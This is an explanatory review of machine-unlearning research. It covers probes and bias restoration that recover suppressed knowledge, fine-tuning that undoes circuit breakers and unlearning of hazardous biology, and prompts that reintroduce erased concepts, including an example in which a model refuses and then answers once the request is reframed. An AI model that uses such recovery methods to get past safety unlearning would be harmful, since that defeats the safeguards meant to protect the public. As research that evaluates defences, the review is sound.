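Samanta and colleagues chose two features, A and B, and in their main experiment gave them exactly opposite directions. A pushes the hidden state one way along a line and B pushes it the other way. After ordinary training, they trained the network further to stop reporting B while it went on reporting the other fifteen features. To do this, they added a penalty for B's output to the error that training reduces. If B has strength t and the network's output for it is y, the part of the total that depends on y is:

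(y − t)² / 16 + y²

This is smallest when y = t/17. A network could therefore meet the objective perfectly by reducing B's output to a seventeenth of its strength, which would preserve everything the output showed about B. In practice, training pushed the output to zero for nearly all inputs.

### Restoring a single bias

The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the output still detected B. AUROC is the probability that B's output is higher for a random input that contains B than for a random input that does not, with a tie counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

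Across 30 networks, the suppression lowered the average AUROC from 0.853 to 0.504. The researchers then restored the old value of B's bias, one of the 144 numbers, and the AUROC rose to 0.820.

Lowering a single bias can hide a difference that the model still represents. Suppose B's score is 0.5 for an input with B and 0.1 for an input without it. If training lowers the bias by 1, the scores become −0.5 and −0.9, and ReLU turns both into zero. The scores still differ before ReLU, so adding 1 to the bias makes the difference visible again. In the real networks, training had also changed B's decoder weights. Restoring those weights alone raised the AUROC only to 0.557, while restoring both the weights and the bias brought back the original output exactly.

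In a larger set of 100 networks, with the threshold set to give about 1 per cent false alarms, the repaired detector caught B in only 35.5 per cent of the inputs that contained it.

Samanta and colleagues also tried a cruder repair that removed the minus sign from negative scores. B's output rose sharply, but it rose most when B was absent, and the AUROC was 0.159, much worse than guessing. An input with only A produced a stronger B output than an input with only B. A larger output is therefore poor evidence of recovery unless it is higher when B is present than when B is absent. Similarly, getting a suppressed image model to draw more men with moustaches would not recover Mario.

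Other networks gave different results. In thirty that learned their own directions instead of starting with an opposite pair, restoring the bias raised the average AUROC only from 0.540 to 0.658, compared with 0.795 before suppression. In networks with an extra trainable layer, the same repair had almost no effect. In a third group, which used a smoother function instead of ReLU, suppression cut the typical size of B's output from 0.136 to 0.007, but the output remained as good a detector as before, with an AUROC of 0.851.

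### When training can change the encoder

In the main experiment, only the decoder and the biases could change, so the hidden state was certain to keep B. When the researchers let the encoder train at the same rate as the decoder, the result was the opposite. The table compares the two versions. A probe is a small predictor trained to read information from hidden states. A linear probe takes a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, while a tree probe can detect more complicated patterns.

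| Measure after suppression | Encoder fixed | Encoder trainable |
|---|---|---|
| Length of B's direction in the hidden state | 0.2000 | 0.0023 |
| AUROC of the output with the old bias restored | 0.820 | 0.501 |
| AUROC of a linear probe | 0.867 | 0.511 |
| AUROC of a tree probe | 0.931 | 0.722 |
| AUROC of a tree probe with noise added | 0.915 | 0.502 |

When the encoder was trainable, B's direction shrank to about a hundredth of its former length, and restoring the bias no longer helped. The linear probe did barely better than chance. The tree probe still detected faint traces of B, but noise a tenth the usual size of the hidden state hid them completely.

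The penalty on B's own output did little to shrink B's direction. Samanta and colleagues took the networks they had suppressed with a fixed encoder, allowed the encoder to change, and trained them in three ways. When they trained only the other fifteen outputs, the length of B's direction fell from 0.2000 to 0.0025. When they did the same with B removed from all the inputs, the length did not change. When they trained only B's output, the length fell only to 0.1756.

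B shrinks because it gets in the way. It moves the hidden state that the other features share, and since B is independent of them, that movement disturbs their outputs without helping to predict them. Under simplified conditions, the researchers prove that B adds this much to the average error:

added error = (σ² / 16) × vᵀHv

Here v is B's direction, σ² is the variance of its strength, and H measures how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction. Shortening v reduces the error. If the other outputs do not respond to some part of v, that part adds no error, so this kind of training leaves it in place.

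Samanta and colleagues do not claim that large language models behave the same way as their small network. In that network, B was independent of every other feature, but a character like Mario comes with red caps, moustaches and Nintendo logos, so information about him helps a model predict other things. Training on those things could then preserve part of what the model learned about him. When B was missing from the inputs, the suppressed feature stayed at full length. That setup resembles training an image model further on pictures that never include Mario, so such training may also leave his representation intact.

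### The cost of deleting a shared direction

Someone could also try to remove B from the hidden state directly, without retraining the encoder. In the 30 networks with opposite directions, deleting B's direction reduced B's AUROC to 0.499, but it also deleted A's direction, because the two lie on the same line. A's average squared error rose from 0.0203 to 0.0457. LEACE, a more careful method that removes what a linear probe could find while changing the hidden state as little as possible, still raised the error to 0.0440. Silencing B's output left A's error at 0.0203.

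When two directions are close but not identical, an edit can delete one and keep the other exactly, at a price. Suppose the edit is linear, meaning that it multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, and let r be the cosine similarity of the two directions. Samanta and colleagues prove that the edit must then stretch some other direction by at least:

1 / √(1 − r²)

Suppose a model's hidden state has just two dimensions. Mario points along the first, at (1, 0), and another moustached man in a cap points at (0.9, 0.436), so r = 0.9. Deleting Mario means sending (1, 0) to zero, which removes the first number from every hidden state. The other man is left with only the 0.436 in the second number, and the edit has to rebuild his whole vector from that. It must therefore turn every 1 in the second number into (2.06, 1), which has a length of about 2.3. Anything else that uses the second number, such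 as the background or random noise, grows by the same factor.

The table shows the edit's side effects at several degrees of similarity. The last column shows how much of the other man would remain if the edit only deleted Mario's direction, without trying to rebuild him.

| Cosine similarity r | Minimum stretching to keep the other man exactly | Length left without rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 87% |
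| 0.9 | 2.3 | 44% |
| 0.99 | 7.1 | 14% |
| 1 | impossible | 0% |

An edit that avoids the stretching must leave part of Mario in place or damage the other man's representation. At r = 0.99, an edit that deletes Mario completely and stretches nothing has to move the other man's vector by at least 86 per cent of its length. A real model has thousands of dimensions and may represent Mario along many of them, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the trade-off worsens as two characters become more alike.

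The bound applies to a linear edit of a finished hidden state. Training that changes the whole encoder can do better. In the autoencoder, the average error of the other fifteen outputs fell from 0.0228 to 0.0152 when the encoder could change. Much of that gain came from letting the encoder change, since networks trained the same way without the penalty reached 0.0165. Losing B therefore did not raise the average error of the other outputs, and may have lowered it slightly by freeing some room.

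Networks only sometimes put features on the same line. In 1,200 further runs, Samanta and colleagues let the encoder learn its own directions. A and B ended up nearly opposite in 5 per cent of runs when they occurred independently, and in 48 per cent when they never appeared together.

### Hidden states in language models

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) argue that something similar can happen in full-size language models. They start from the model's last step, where a decoder turns the hidden state into a score for every token and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score does not change the probabilities, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same result as scores of 7, 6 and 5.

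Suppose, then, that moving the hidden state in some direction raises every token's score equally. A model could store the answer to a question along that direction, and no output would ever reveal it. Reisizadeh and colleagues express this as two limits, in simplified notation:

information in the output ≤ ε² × Var(μ)

information in the hidden state ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ) / τ²)

Here, μ is how far the sensitive fact moves the hidden state along the direction, N(μ) measures how widely μ varies, τ² is the variance of the noise, and ε measures how unevenly the direction changes the scores. If ε is zero, the output contains no information about the fact. The second limit does not depend on ε, so even then the hidden state can carry information about the fact. If N(μ) is three times τ², for example, it carries at least one bit, enough to answer a yes-or-no question.

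The theorem shows that such a gap can exist, but not that unlearning usually creates one. An ordinary decoder may have no direction with ε equal to zero. The proof also assumes that the hidden state contains noise unrelated to the text, whereas an ordinary model computes the same hidden state whenever it is given the same text. The simpler point about adding a constant to every score does not depend on that assumption.

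To look for real cases, the researchers took models after unlearning and trained a new decoder on the hidden states of each layer. The decoder learned to write out the forgotten answers from 80 per cent of the questions, and the researchers tested it on the other 20 per cent. They used three standard sets of material:

- TOFU, with 400 questions about 20 invented authors
- MUSE-News, with BBC articles, from the same benchmark as the *MUSE* test on the Harry Potter novels
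- WMDP-Bio, with questions about dangerous biology

On all three, the new decoders generally recovered more than the models' own answers revealed. One question from the news set asked in which year the television presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. Three models, each put through a different unlearning method, answered 2004, 2001 and 2000. The decoders trained on a layer near the end of each model all gave the correct year, 2005.

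The results for a method called RMU show that the amount of knowledge found in a model depends on the probe. RMU pushes the hidden states for unwanted text towards a random direction. On multiple-choice questions about biology, the model scored 31.2 per cent after RMU and 42.5 per cent after NPO, one of the methods tested on Harry Potter. Earlier linear probes had also found little in the RMU model, but the decoders that wrote full answers recovered more from RMU than from NPO. A model can fail to rank four options correctly while its hidden states still contain enough information for a decoder to write an answer.

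These tests did not include a comparison model that had never trained on the material. The decoder has many adjustable weights of its own and was trained on most of the forgotten questions. TOFU has twenty questions about each author, so a decoder could learn something about an author from sixteen of them and use it on the other four. Some of the measured leakage may therefore come from the decoder.

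### Training a model against a probe

Reisizadeh and colleagues propose a remedy called PARS, which makes the probe part of the training. Probes on four layers learn to extract the forgotten text, and the model learns to make them fail while it also learns to give other answers as before:

loss = forgetting loss + α × retention loss − β × average probe loss

A high probe loss means the probes are doing badly, so the minus sign rewards the model for hidden states that are hard to read. The researchers used NPO for the forgetting loss.

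They then trained each model for 75 steps on a small part of the forgotten news and measured how much of the news it recovered. The scores in the table run from 0 to 100. SAM is a version of NPO designed to withstand this kind of retraining.

| Model | Recitation | Recitation after retraining | Questions | Questions after retraining | Questions on retained news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – | 55.2 |
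| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 | 41.8 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 | 42.6 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 | 41.7 |

PARS reduced the recovery of whole passages by about a third compared with SAM, but had less effect on the questions. All three methods also cut about a quarter from the model's score on news it was supposed to keep. On TOFU, PARS was no better than plain NPO after retraining. It added about two hours to the training time on each set and needed 15 to 50 per cent more memory.

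Yu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade*, intervene at three points instead. They first compare how strongly each part of the model responds to the material it should forget and the material it should keep, and reduce the excess response in the 20 parts where it is largest. Next, they move the hidden states for the material to be forgotten closer together, which should make them harder to tell apart. Finally, they directly lower the probability of the answers to be forgotten, as most other methods do.

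The next table shows what happened when they left out some of these steps, using a Llama model with 3 billion weights and the invented authors from TOFU. Overlap measures how closely the model's answers match the ones it was meant to forget. Extraction strength measures how readily the model reproduces those answers when prompted. Utility combines several tests of what the model should keep. All three run from 0 to 1.

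| Model | Overlap | Extraction strength | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.926 | 0.890 | 0.666 |
| Trained without the forgotten authors | 0.386 | 0.065 | 0.650 |
| Cascade, last step only | 0.264 | 0.644 | 0.633 |
| Cascade without the last step | 0.830 | 0.776 | 0.659 |
| Cascade, all three steps | 0.018 | 0.178 | 0.615 |

Lowering the answers' probability suppressed much of the output but left the extraction strength high. Changing only the model's internals left even the output mostly intact. Combining the two steps worked much better, but the result still differed from a model that had never trained on these authors. That model's answers overlapped with the correct ones by 0.386, because a reasonable guess uses many of the same words. Cascade's model refused to answer, which brought the overlap close to zero, yet its extraction strength was nearly three times as high as that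 of the model never trained on the authors.

Yu and colleagues also trained a model simply to say that it did not know. Its overlap was 0.034, almost as low as Cascade's, but its extraction strength was 0.711. Two models can therefore reveal similarly little in ordinary use, even though the forgotten text is far easier to extract from one of them.

They used two kinds of probe to examine the hidden states of Cascade's model. One was trained to distinguish hidden states for forgotten authors from those for retained authors, and its AUROC fell from 0.819 on the original model to 0.621. This drop is hard to interpret without a comparison, because a model trained only on the retained authors might show a clear difference between the two groups simply because it had seen only one of them. The other probe was used to pick out the right answer. It succeeded on the first attempt in 4.2 per cent of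 cases, compared with 5.7 per cent on the original model, which could answer the questions almost word for word. Since this probe missed most of what the original model knew, its slightly lower score on Cascade's model gives little assurance that the knowledge is gone.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their probes do not prove irreversible deletion. In one example, their model refused to name an author born in Seoul, but gave the correct name, Tae-ho Park, when it was told that the prompt was testing memorisation and was asked for the exact answer.

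### What a successful probe can prove

A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the model's abilities. Belinkov (2021) warns in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe may memorise its training data instead of reading the hidden states. Researchers check for this with control tasks, whose labels are arbitrary, so a probe can do well only by memorising them.

The information may also be present but useless to the model. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained models on tasks where knowing a particular grammatical property did not help, and probes could still recover that property from the hidden states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, explains that a hidden state can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. So even if a probe detects Mario in an image model's hidden states,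 the model may not be able to draw him.

One way to check is to change the model and watch its behaviour. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from the hidden states and measures whether the model then performs worse at its task. Restoring the bias in the autoencoder is a similar test, and it is stronger evidence than a probe because the detector is the network's own decoder.

A probe's score also needs a baseline, which *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) requires before a successful probe counts as evidence that information survived. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) show how high the baseline can be in *Erased, but Not Gone*. They used several methods to make an image classifier forget aeroplanes, one of its ten classes, then trained a linear probe on its hidden states to identify all ten classes.

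| Classifier | Aeroplanes recognised by the classifier | Aeroplanes recognised by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% |
| Retrained without aeroplanes | 0% | 45.1% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% |
| SSD | 0% | 70.2% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 74.7% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 83.4% |

The probe recognised 45.1 per cent of aeroplanes in a network that had never trained on one, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. The network had presumably learned about wings from birds and metal hulls from ships, and the probe could combine them. A probe for Mario would likewise have some success in a model trained only on other men with caps and moustaches. The scores of 70 per cent and more are well above the 45.1 per cent baseline, so they suggest that three of the methods left some information behind.

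SCRUB scores almost the same as the baseline, but other measurements do not support the conclusion that it worked like retraining. Yong and colleagues compared the hidden states of whole networks on a scale where 1 means identical structure. On the aeroplane pictures, networks retrained separately without aeroplanes scored 0.800 against one another, while SCRUB's network scored 0.517 against the retrained networks.

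### What a failed probe leaves open

When a probe finds nothing, either the information is absent or the probe is too weak, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* also points out. In the autoencoder, the linear probe missed traces that the tree probe found. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) applied different tests to language models in which the answer was already known, to learn how far to trust each test.

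Kaleem taught two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B, the birthplaces of invented people. For comparison, he trained other copies without 48 of those people. He also needed copies that certainly still contained the facts but didn't give them, so he froze the lower layers and used NPO on the upper ones to suppress the answers. The lower layers therefore processed every question exactly as before.

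He then used AUROC to compare each model with one that had never learned the 48 birthplaces. A score of 0.5 means the two models are indistinguishable on a given test. Judged by their answers alone, the copies with frozen layers scored between 0.51 and 0.58, so an ordinary test would have counted the birthplaces as forgotten. A linear probe distinguished the models better, as did training the model again on half of the forgotten people and measuring how much it improved on the other half.

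| Qwen3 model | Linear probe, last layer | Training again |
|---|---|---|
| Facts hidden in frozen layers | 0.83–0.88 | 0.65–0.80 |
| NPO on the whole model | 0.57–0.62 | 0.58–0.61 |
| RMU | 0.50 | 0.82 |

For RMU, the two tests give conflicting results. The probe found no more in the RMU model than in a model that had never learned the facts, yet with further training the RMU model picked up the facts far more easily than the never-taught model did. Kaleem suggests that the weights may remain close to their earlier values even when a linear probe can no longer read anything from the hidden states. He sees the same conflict for NPO, but the scores in the table are all similar and fairly close to 0.5. His case for NPO depends on a different scale, on which the NPO model regained 70 to 84 per cent as much as the model that still knew the facts. He ran the retraining test on only one never-taught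 model, so nobody knows how much that figure would vary by chance.

A simple test flagged every model that had gone through unlearning by checking whether it gave the true answer an unusually low probability. A model that never learned where someone was born should not rate the correct city as especially unlikely. After RMU, the Qwen3 model gave the correct city a probability about 2,400 times lower than the never-taught model did, and after NPO the factor was more than ten billion. Part of the NPO drop was general damage, since probabilities also fell for people none of the models had learned about, but they fell considerably further for the forgotten people. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) found a smaller gap of the same kind in models that matched a never-taught one on the question wordings used in training. When the wording was new, they rated the forgotten facts about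 17 times less likely.

Reisizadeh and colleagues credit PARS with making the forgotten answers extremely improbable. On their scale, where a lower score means less sign of memorisation, the original model scored −1.8, the other methods between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS −104.6. They do not give a score for a model that had never seen the material, but it is unlikely to be nearly that low. In a model made to forget Harry Potter, an extremely low probability for "Hermione" could similarly be a sign that the training had singled her out.

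Kaleem's models are tiny by current standards, and each fact is a single word, so the exact scores may not carry over to a commercial model. The probability test doesn't need access to the hidden states, but it needs a matching model that never trained on the material. For a large commercial model, that means doing the retraining that unlearning was supposed to avoid.

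## Leaving the character out of the training data

If a model has never trained on Mario, developers don't have to find him in its weights afterwards. Researchers often call retraining from scratch without the unwanted data the "gold standard" of machine unlearning, because data left out of training cannot have affected the weights.

Bogen and colleagues keep that phrase in quotation marks because the guarantee covers only the items the company deletes. A character may also appear in thousands of items that nobody thought to look for.

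### The cost of starting again

Training Stable Diffusion 2, an image model from 2022, took an estimated 200,000 hours of processor time on A100 graphics processors, according to *CommonCanvas* (Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues, 2024). The researchers made training 2.71 times as fast, which would still leave about 74,000 hours. Depending on the hardware, one run could take from a few weeks to more than a month, whereas the fastest editing methods erase a hundred concepts in seconds. A company could wait and handle several complaints in one run, but it would have to retrain the whole model for each new batch.

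The company may also lack the data. Alkhatib and colleagues point out that the owner of a finished model often no longer has access to all of its training data. The training set for Stable Diffusion 2 came from LAION-2B, which lists about two billion web addresses and captions but does not include the pictures. When Gokaslan and colleagues tried to download the pictures, they could get only about 1.1 billion, because many of the links had stopped working. A model retrained on the remaining pictures would differ from the original in many ways unrelated to Mario.

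A company can reduce the amount of retraining by planning for deletion from the beginning. Alkhatib and colleagues describe SISA, a 2021 method that splits the training data into separate parts, trains a small model on each and combines their answers. To delete a photograph, the company retrains only the model whose part contained it. This works well for a single photograph, but it would not reduce the retraining needed to remove Mario, because his pictures would probably be in every part. It also can't help with a model already trained in the ordinary way.

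Outsiders would then have to trust the company's claim that it had retrained. The company could publish a log of every batch of training data and how each one changed the weights, but Alkhatib and colleagues cite a theorem showing that such a log can be false. Different batches can produce the same changes, so a company that had trained on a user's data could, in principle, present a log containing only other data. The theorem assumes that the company can choose its batches freely and draw on unlimited data. It would be harder for the company to deceive an auditor who watched the training.

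### Mickey Mouse in the holiday photographs

The best-known example of a model trained without official pictures of a character is CommonCanvas, a family of image models that Gokaslan and colleagues built to avoid copyright problems in general. They started with 100 million pictures and other media from the photo-sharing site Flickr, all under Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse a work on certain conditions. They left out pictures whose licences forbid altered versions and kept about 67 million, of which 26 million also allowed commercial use.

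Fewer than a third of the pictures came with any text, and that text was often only a title or a web address. The researchers therefore used BLIP-2, a model that describes pictures, to write all the captions. They compare the process to a game of telephone, in which a message changes as people pass it on. In their example, BLIP-2 described a picture of Snoopy as "a black and white cartoon dog with black ears". From that caption, CommonCanvas drew a black and white cartoon dog that did not look like Snoopy.

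The first results were encouraging. When asked for Elsa from *Frozen*, Stable Diffusion 2 drew a recognisable Elsa, but a small CommonCanvas model did not, and it also failed to reproduce the characters from *The Lion King*. People who compared pictures from the largest CommonCanvas model and Stable Diffusion 2 had no statistically significant preference for either, so the model had not avoided Elsa just by drawing badly.

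But the prompt "ice princess" produced someone who closely resembled Elsa, and a prompt for a teenage wizard with round glasses produced someone who looked like Harry Potter. These pictures came from a version of the model trained on more than twice as many photographs as the one that had failed to draw Elsa by name, so the two results are not directly comparable. Gokaslan and colleagues judged that their model's pictures resembled the characters less than Stable Diffusion 2's did, but they did not count how often either model drew the characters.

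Bogen and colleagues then showed that the prompt "Mickey Mouse" was enough to make CommonCanvas draw a recognisable Mickey. The training set contained no unlicensed pictures of him, but it did include people's own photographs that showed him, some of them from Disney World. A visitor who photographs Mickey at a theme park can license the photograph for others to use, but cannot give them Disney's permission to use the character.

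Photographs may not have been the only source. The researchers trained CommonCanvas's image generator from scratch, but the text encoder and BLIP-2 were both existing models trained on LAION. Either could have connected the name with the photographs. BLIP-2 may have recognised Mickey and written his name in some captions, or the text encoder may have learned from the web that "Mickey Mouse" means something like a cartoon mouse with large round ears. A company that retrains only its image generator can therefore bring back information about a character through the other models it uses.

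In October 2026, Alkhatib and colleagues repeated the test with a larger CommonCanvas model and got recognisable pictures of Mickey, Spider-Man, Darth Vader, Iron Man and SpongeBob. Most of the prompts were little more than the character's name. The researchers published only one or two pictures of each character, and used guidance strengths of 10 to 20, which make a picture follow its prompt unusually closely. The results show that the model can draw these characters, but not how often it does.

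Alkhatib and colleagues conclude that a retrained model is an unreliable standard. They argue that if a model draws SpongeBob without having trained on him, the data is already clean and there is nothing to unlearn. CommonCanvas is a poor example, because their paper also shows a picture of each of the five characters from its training set. The data contained no official artwork, but it did contain the characters, and a company could still have deleted those pictures. The experiment is stronger evidence that checking licences does not remove characters than that a model can draw a character it has never seen.

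### Which pictures count as Spider-Man

A company that went beyond checking licences would have to decide which images count as pictures of Spider-Man. Film stills and comic-book covers obviously do, and a Halloween costume probably does too, since it copies the suit. A birthday cake with his mask on it, a toy at the back of a crowded shelf, and a red and blue tracksuit with a web pattern are less clear. Bogen and colleagues describe the same difficulty when a person asks a company to delete all pictures of them and the company has to decide whether that includes family photographs and pictures with the person in the background.

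Deleting too much of the training data ruins the model, but deleting too little leaves pictures of the costumes for the new model to learn from. Even a perfectly accurate deletion would prevent some lawful uses, because a model that has never seen Spider-Man cannot draw a parody of him.

The company would also need a detector to find the pictures, and the detector would make mistakes. Suppose 7,000 of 70 million training pictures show Spider-Man, and the detector has the same error rates as the output filter in the earlier example. If it catches 95 per cent of the pictures of Spider-Man and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, it would miss 350 pictures of him and delete about 700,000 others. At the lower threshold, which catches 99 per cent and wrongly flags 5 per cent, it would miss only 70 but delete about 3.5 million others.

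These false alarms matter less than they would in an output filter, where each one blocks a picture that a user asked for. Gokaslan and colleagues trained versions of Stable Diffusion 2 on random samples of different sizes, and 10 million pictures gave about the same image quality scores as 1.1 billion. A company could therefore delete a few million pictures with little effect on those scores. But the wrongly deleted pictures would mostly show other superheroes and people in masks, and a general quality score would hardly change if the model got worse at drawing them. The experiments also do not show whether 70 remaining pictures, or 350, would be enough for a model to learn Spider-Man.

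Under American copyright law, someone who independently creates a similar work has not infringed. A company might therefore retrain its model without an artist's drawings, show that the new model still draws the same character, and argue in court that the drawings were not the cause. Bogen and colleagues reject this argument because copies of the drawings, or works based on them, may still be in the data. They also see a flaw in the opposite argument, that the drawings must have been the cause if the new model's pictures are different, because two models trained on identical data can also produce different pictures.

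### Filtering a subject out of a language model

The strongest evidence for leaving data out comes from research on dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a language model from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text.

Their filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms from a list that another language model compiled from scientific papers, and keeps any document that contains fewer than two of them. This clears more than 90 per cent of the documents with very little computing. A small classifier then selects which of the rest to delete. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and deleted every document with two or more of the terms, which removed 8.42 per cent of the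 main training set. The two-stage filter used less than 1 per cent as much computing as the training itself.

The filtered models did no better than chance on questions where they had to rate each possible answer separately. They did not appear to do worse on tests of general knowledge and common sense. O'Brien and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions that other models could answer from the options alone, because picking the longest answer was right 46 per cent of the time on the original test.

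The researchers compared filtering the training data with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its hidden states whenever it processes the unwanted material. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions, but further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, with no special connection to the dangerous biology, quickly undid it. The same training had no effect on the filtered models.

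The researchers then trained the models on the dangerous biology. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, because they had no hidden knowledge to recover and had to learn the subject from the beginning.

Filtering whole documents also removes harmless text, such as the rest of a long article that mentions the subject once. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead, using medicine as a test. This reduced the models' medical ability as much as filtering documents did, with less damage to the abilities they wanted to keep. The effect grew with model size, and in the largest models they found that learning medicine took 7,000 times as much computing. Filtering could also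 work despite mistakes in the labels if the model had enough training.

This approach could suit Harry Potter better than Mario. A list of words such as "Hogwarts" and "Quidditch" would find most passages about the series, and token filtering could remove a paragraph about Harry from an article on British cinema and keep the rest. The company would have to filter reviews, fan fiction and encyclopaedia articles as well as the novels, because Lee and colleagues' comparison model learned part of the story from a wiki alone. For Mario, a word list would catch only captions that name him, so the company would also need a detector for the pictures.

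The resistance to later training probably won't carry over to Mario either. Dangerous biology takes a great deal of text to learn, while a few pictures can show almost everything about Mario's appearance, and techniques such as DreamBooth need only a handful. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) found that a few pictures could also restore a concept erased from an image model, although this worked less well when the erasure had replaced the concept more deeply. A model that had never seen Mario might need more pictures or more training than an erased one, but there is little reason to expect its resistance to last 10,000 steps.

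Filtering the training data is also possible only for whoever trains the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that it takes a great deal of computing, large datasets and access to the training process, while a filter on prompts or outputs requires none of these. A small company that builds its service on someone else's image model has to accept that model's training data.

### Putting the character back through the prompt

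Even a model with no information about a character can use information that the user supplies. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues call this "ununlearning" in *UnUnlearning* (2024).

Their example is a model that must not know about tigers. The model defines a cat as something with certain ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger as a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra as something big and striped that gallops. The company removes the tiger completely, but the model still needs "cat", as well as "big" and "striped" for the zebra. A user can therefore define a tiger in one sentence and then ask questions about it. Deleting "big" and "striped" too would damage the model's knowledge of zebras.

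Shumailov and colleagues argue that no unlearning method can prevent this, because the best possible result is a model that never trained on the tiger, and the trick works on that model too. They conclude that a company still needs to filter requests and answers. They support this with examples instead of an experiment, but O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea on their filtered models, using 1,000 questions they wrote based on the summaries of biology papers. When the relevant summary was in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, even though they had never trained on the subject.

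Circuit breaking, which had failed quickly under further training, did better here, making models resist answering even when the prompt contained the answer. Combining it with filtering therefore protected against either attack alone. But none of the defences held when the researchers both trained the models on the unwanted biology and put the summary in the prompt.

A character is harder to describe than a tiger. The CommonCanvas version of Snoopy shows how much a short caption can lose, and a user would have to describe the shape of his nose and the proportions of his head to get much closer. Many services let users avoid this problem by uploading a picture for the model to edit or copy from. A model that can do this well for an unfamiliar face or toy can presumably do it for Mario.

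In these cases the user gives the model a copy of the character. That makes accidental infringement much less likely, since someone who only wants a plumber won't upload a picture of Mario. Supplying the character this way could also be useful to a company with a licence. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a service could give a filtered model access to a database of sensitive biology only when it was working for trusted users. Similarly, an image service could train its model without Elsa and supply reference pictures of her only to customers with permission to use them.

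### Rebuilding something from related knowledge

A model might also work out the missing material itself. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this with 20 famous algorithms, the step-by-step procedures that programs use to solve standard problems, such as Dijkstra's algorithm for finding the shortest routes through a network.

Retraining a model without each algorithm would have cost too much, so the researchers used unlearning, rewarding three small open models for readable answers that revealed nothing about the chosen algorithm. They then gave each model a programming problem with a time limit meant to rule out slower methods. The model could run its code, and after a failed attempt a second copy of the same model explained what had gone wrong.

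Each model made 128 attempts per algorithm with no hint, 128 with a general hint about the approach and 128 with a step-by-step explanation in words. The table gives the average percentage of successful attempts.

| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1 | 38.8 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6 | 13.3 | 46.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2 | 40.5 | 73.2 |

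Without hints, the models between them recovered 11 of the algorithms and missed the other nine. Qwen3-4B-Thinking found Dijkstra's algorithm in 55.5 per cent of attempts. No model found Strassen's method for multiplying matrices, which depends on a much less obvious trick, until it had the step-by-step explanation. Gemma then succeeded in 88.3 per cent of attempts.

Some of the successes may have come from memory. When the researchers questioned Qwen3-4B-Thinking about Dijkstra's algorithm after the unlearning, 28 per cent of its answers still revealed some knowledge of it. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the recovery rates as an approximate upper limit on what the models could reinvent. But the unlearning also did some general damage, which would have made recovery harder. Gemma's average score on a mathematics test, for example, fell from 82.2 to 68.0. The models are also far smaller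 than the strongest current ones, which would probably reinvent more.

In a second experiment, the researchers left the weights unchanged and only stopped four models, including two larger ones, from writing the algorithm's name or parts of it while they worked. The average success rate fell by 23.2 percentage points, although the models had lost none of their knowledge. Failure to recover an algorithm is therefore weak evidence that a model has forgotten it, since the model may only lack the name as a cue.

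An algorithm is much easier to reinvent than a character, because the problem restricts the possible answers and a model can run its code to see whether it is getting closer. Nothing about a plumber in a video game requires a red cap with an M on it, white gloves or a particular moustache. If Mario's design consisted of ten independent features with four plausible choices for each, a random guess would get all ten right about once in a million attempts. People would recognise him from fewer than ten, and some choices are likelier than others, but the model would still have no way to check whether it had arrived at Mario.

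The parts of a character that follow from the name are easier to infer. A model trained without Spider-Man could still infer from his name that he should have something to do with spiders, and might well give him a web. It would be unlikely to produce the right pattern of red and blue.
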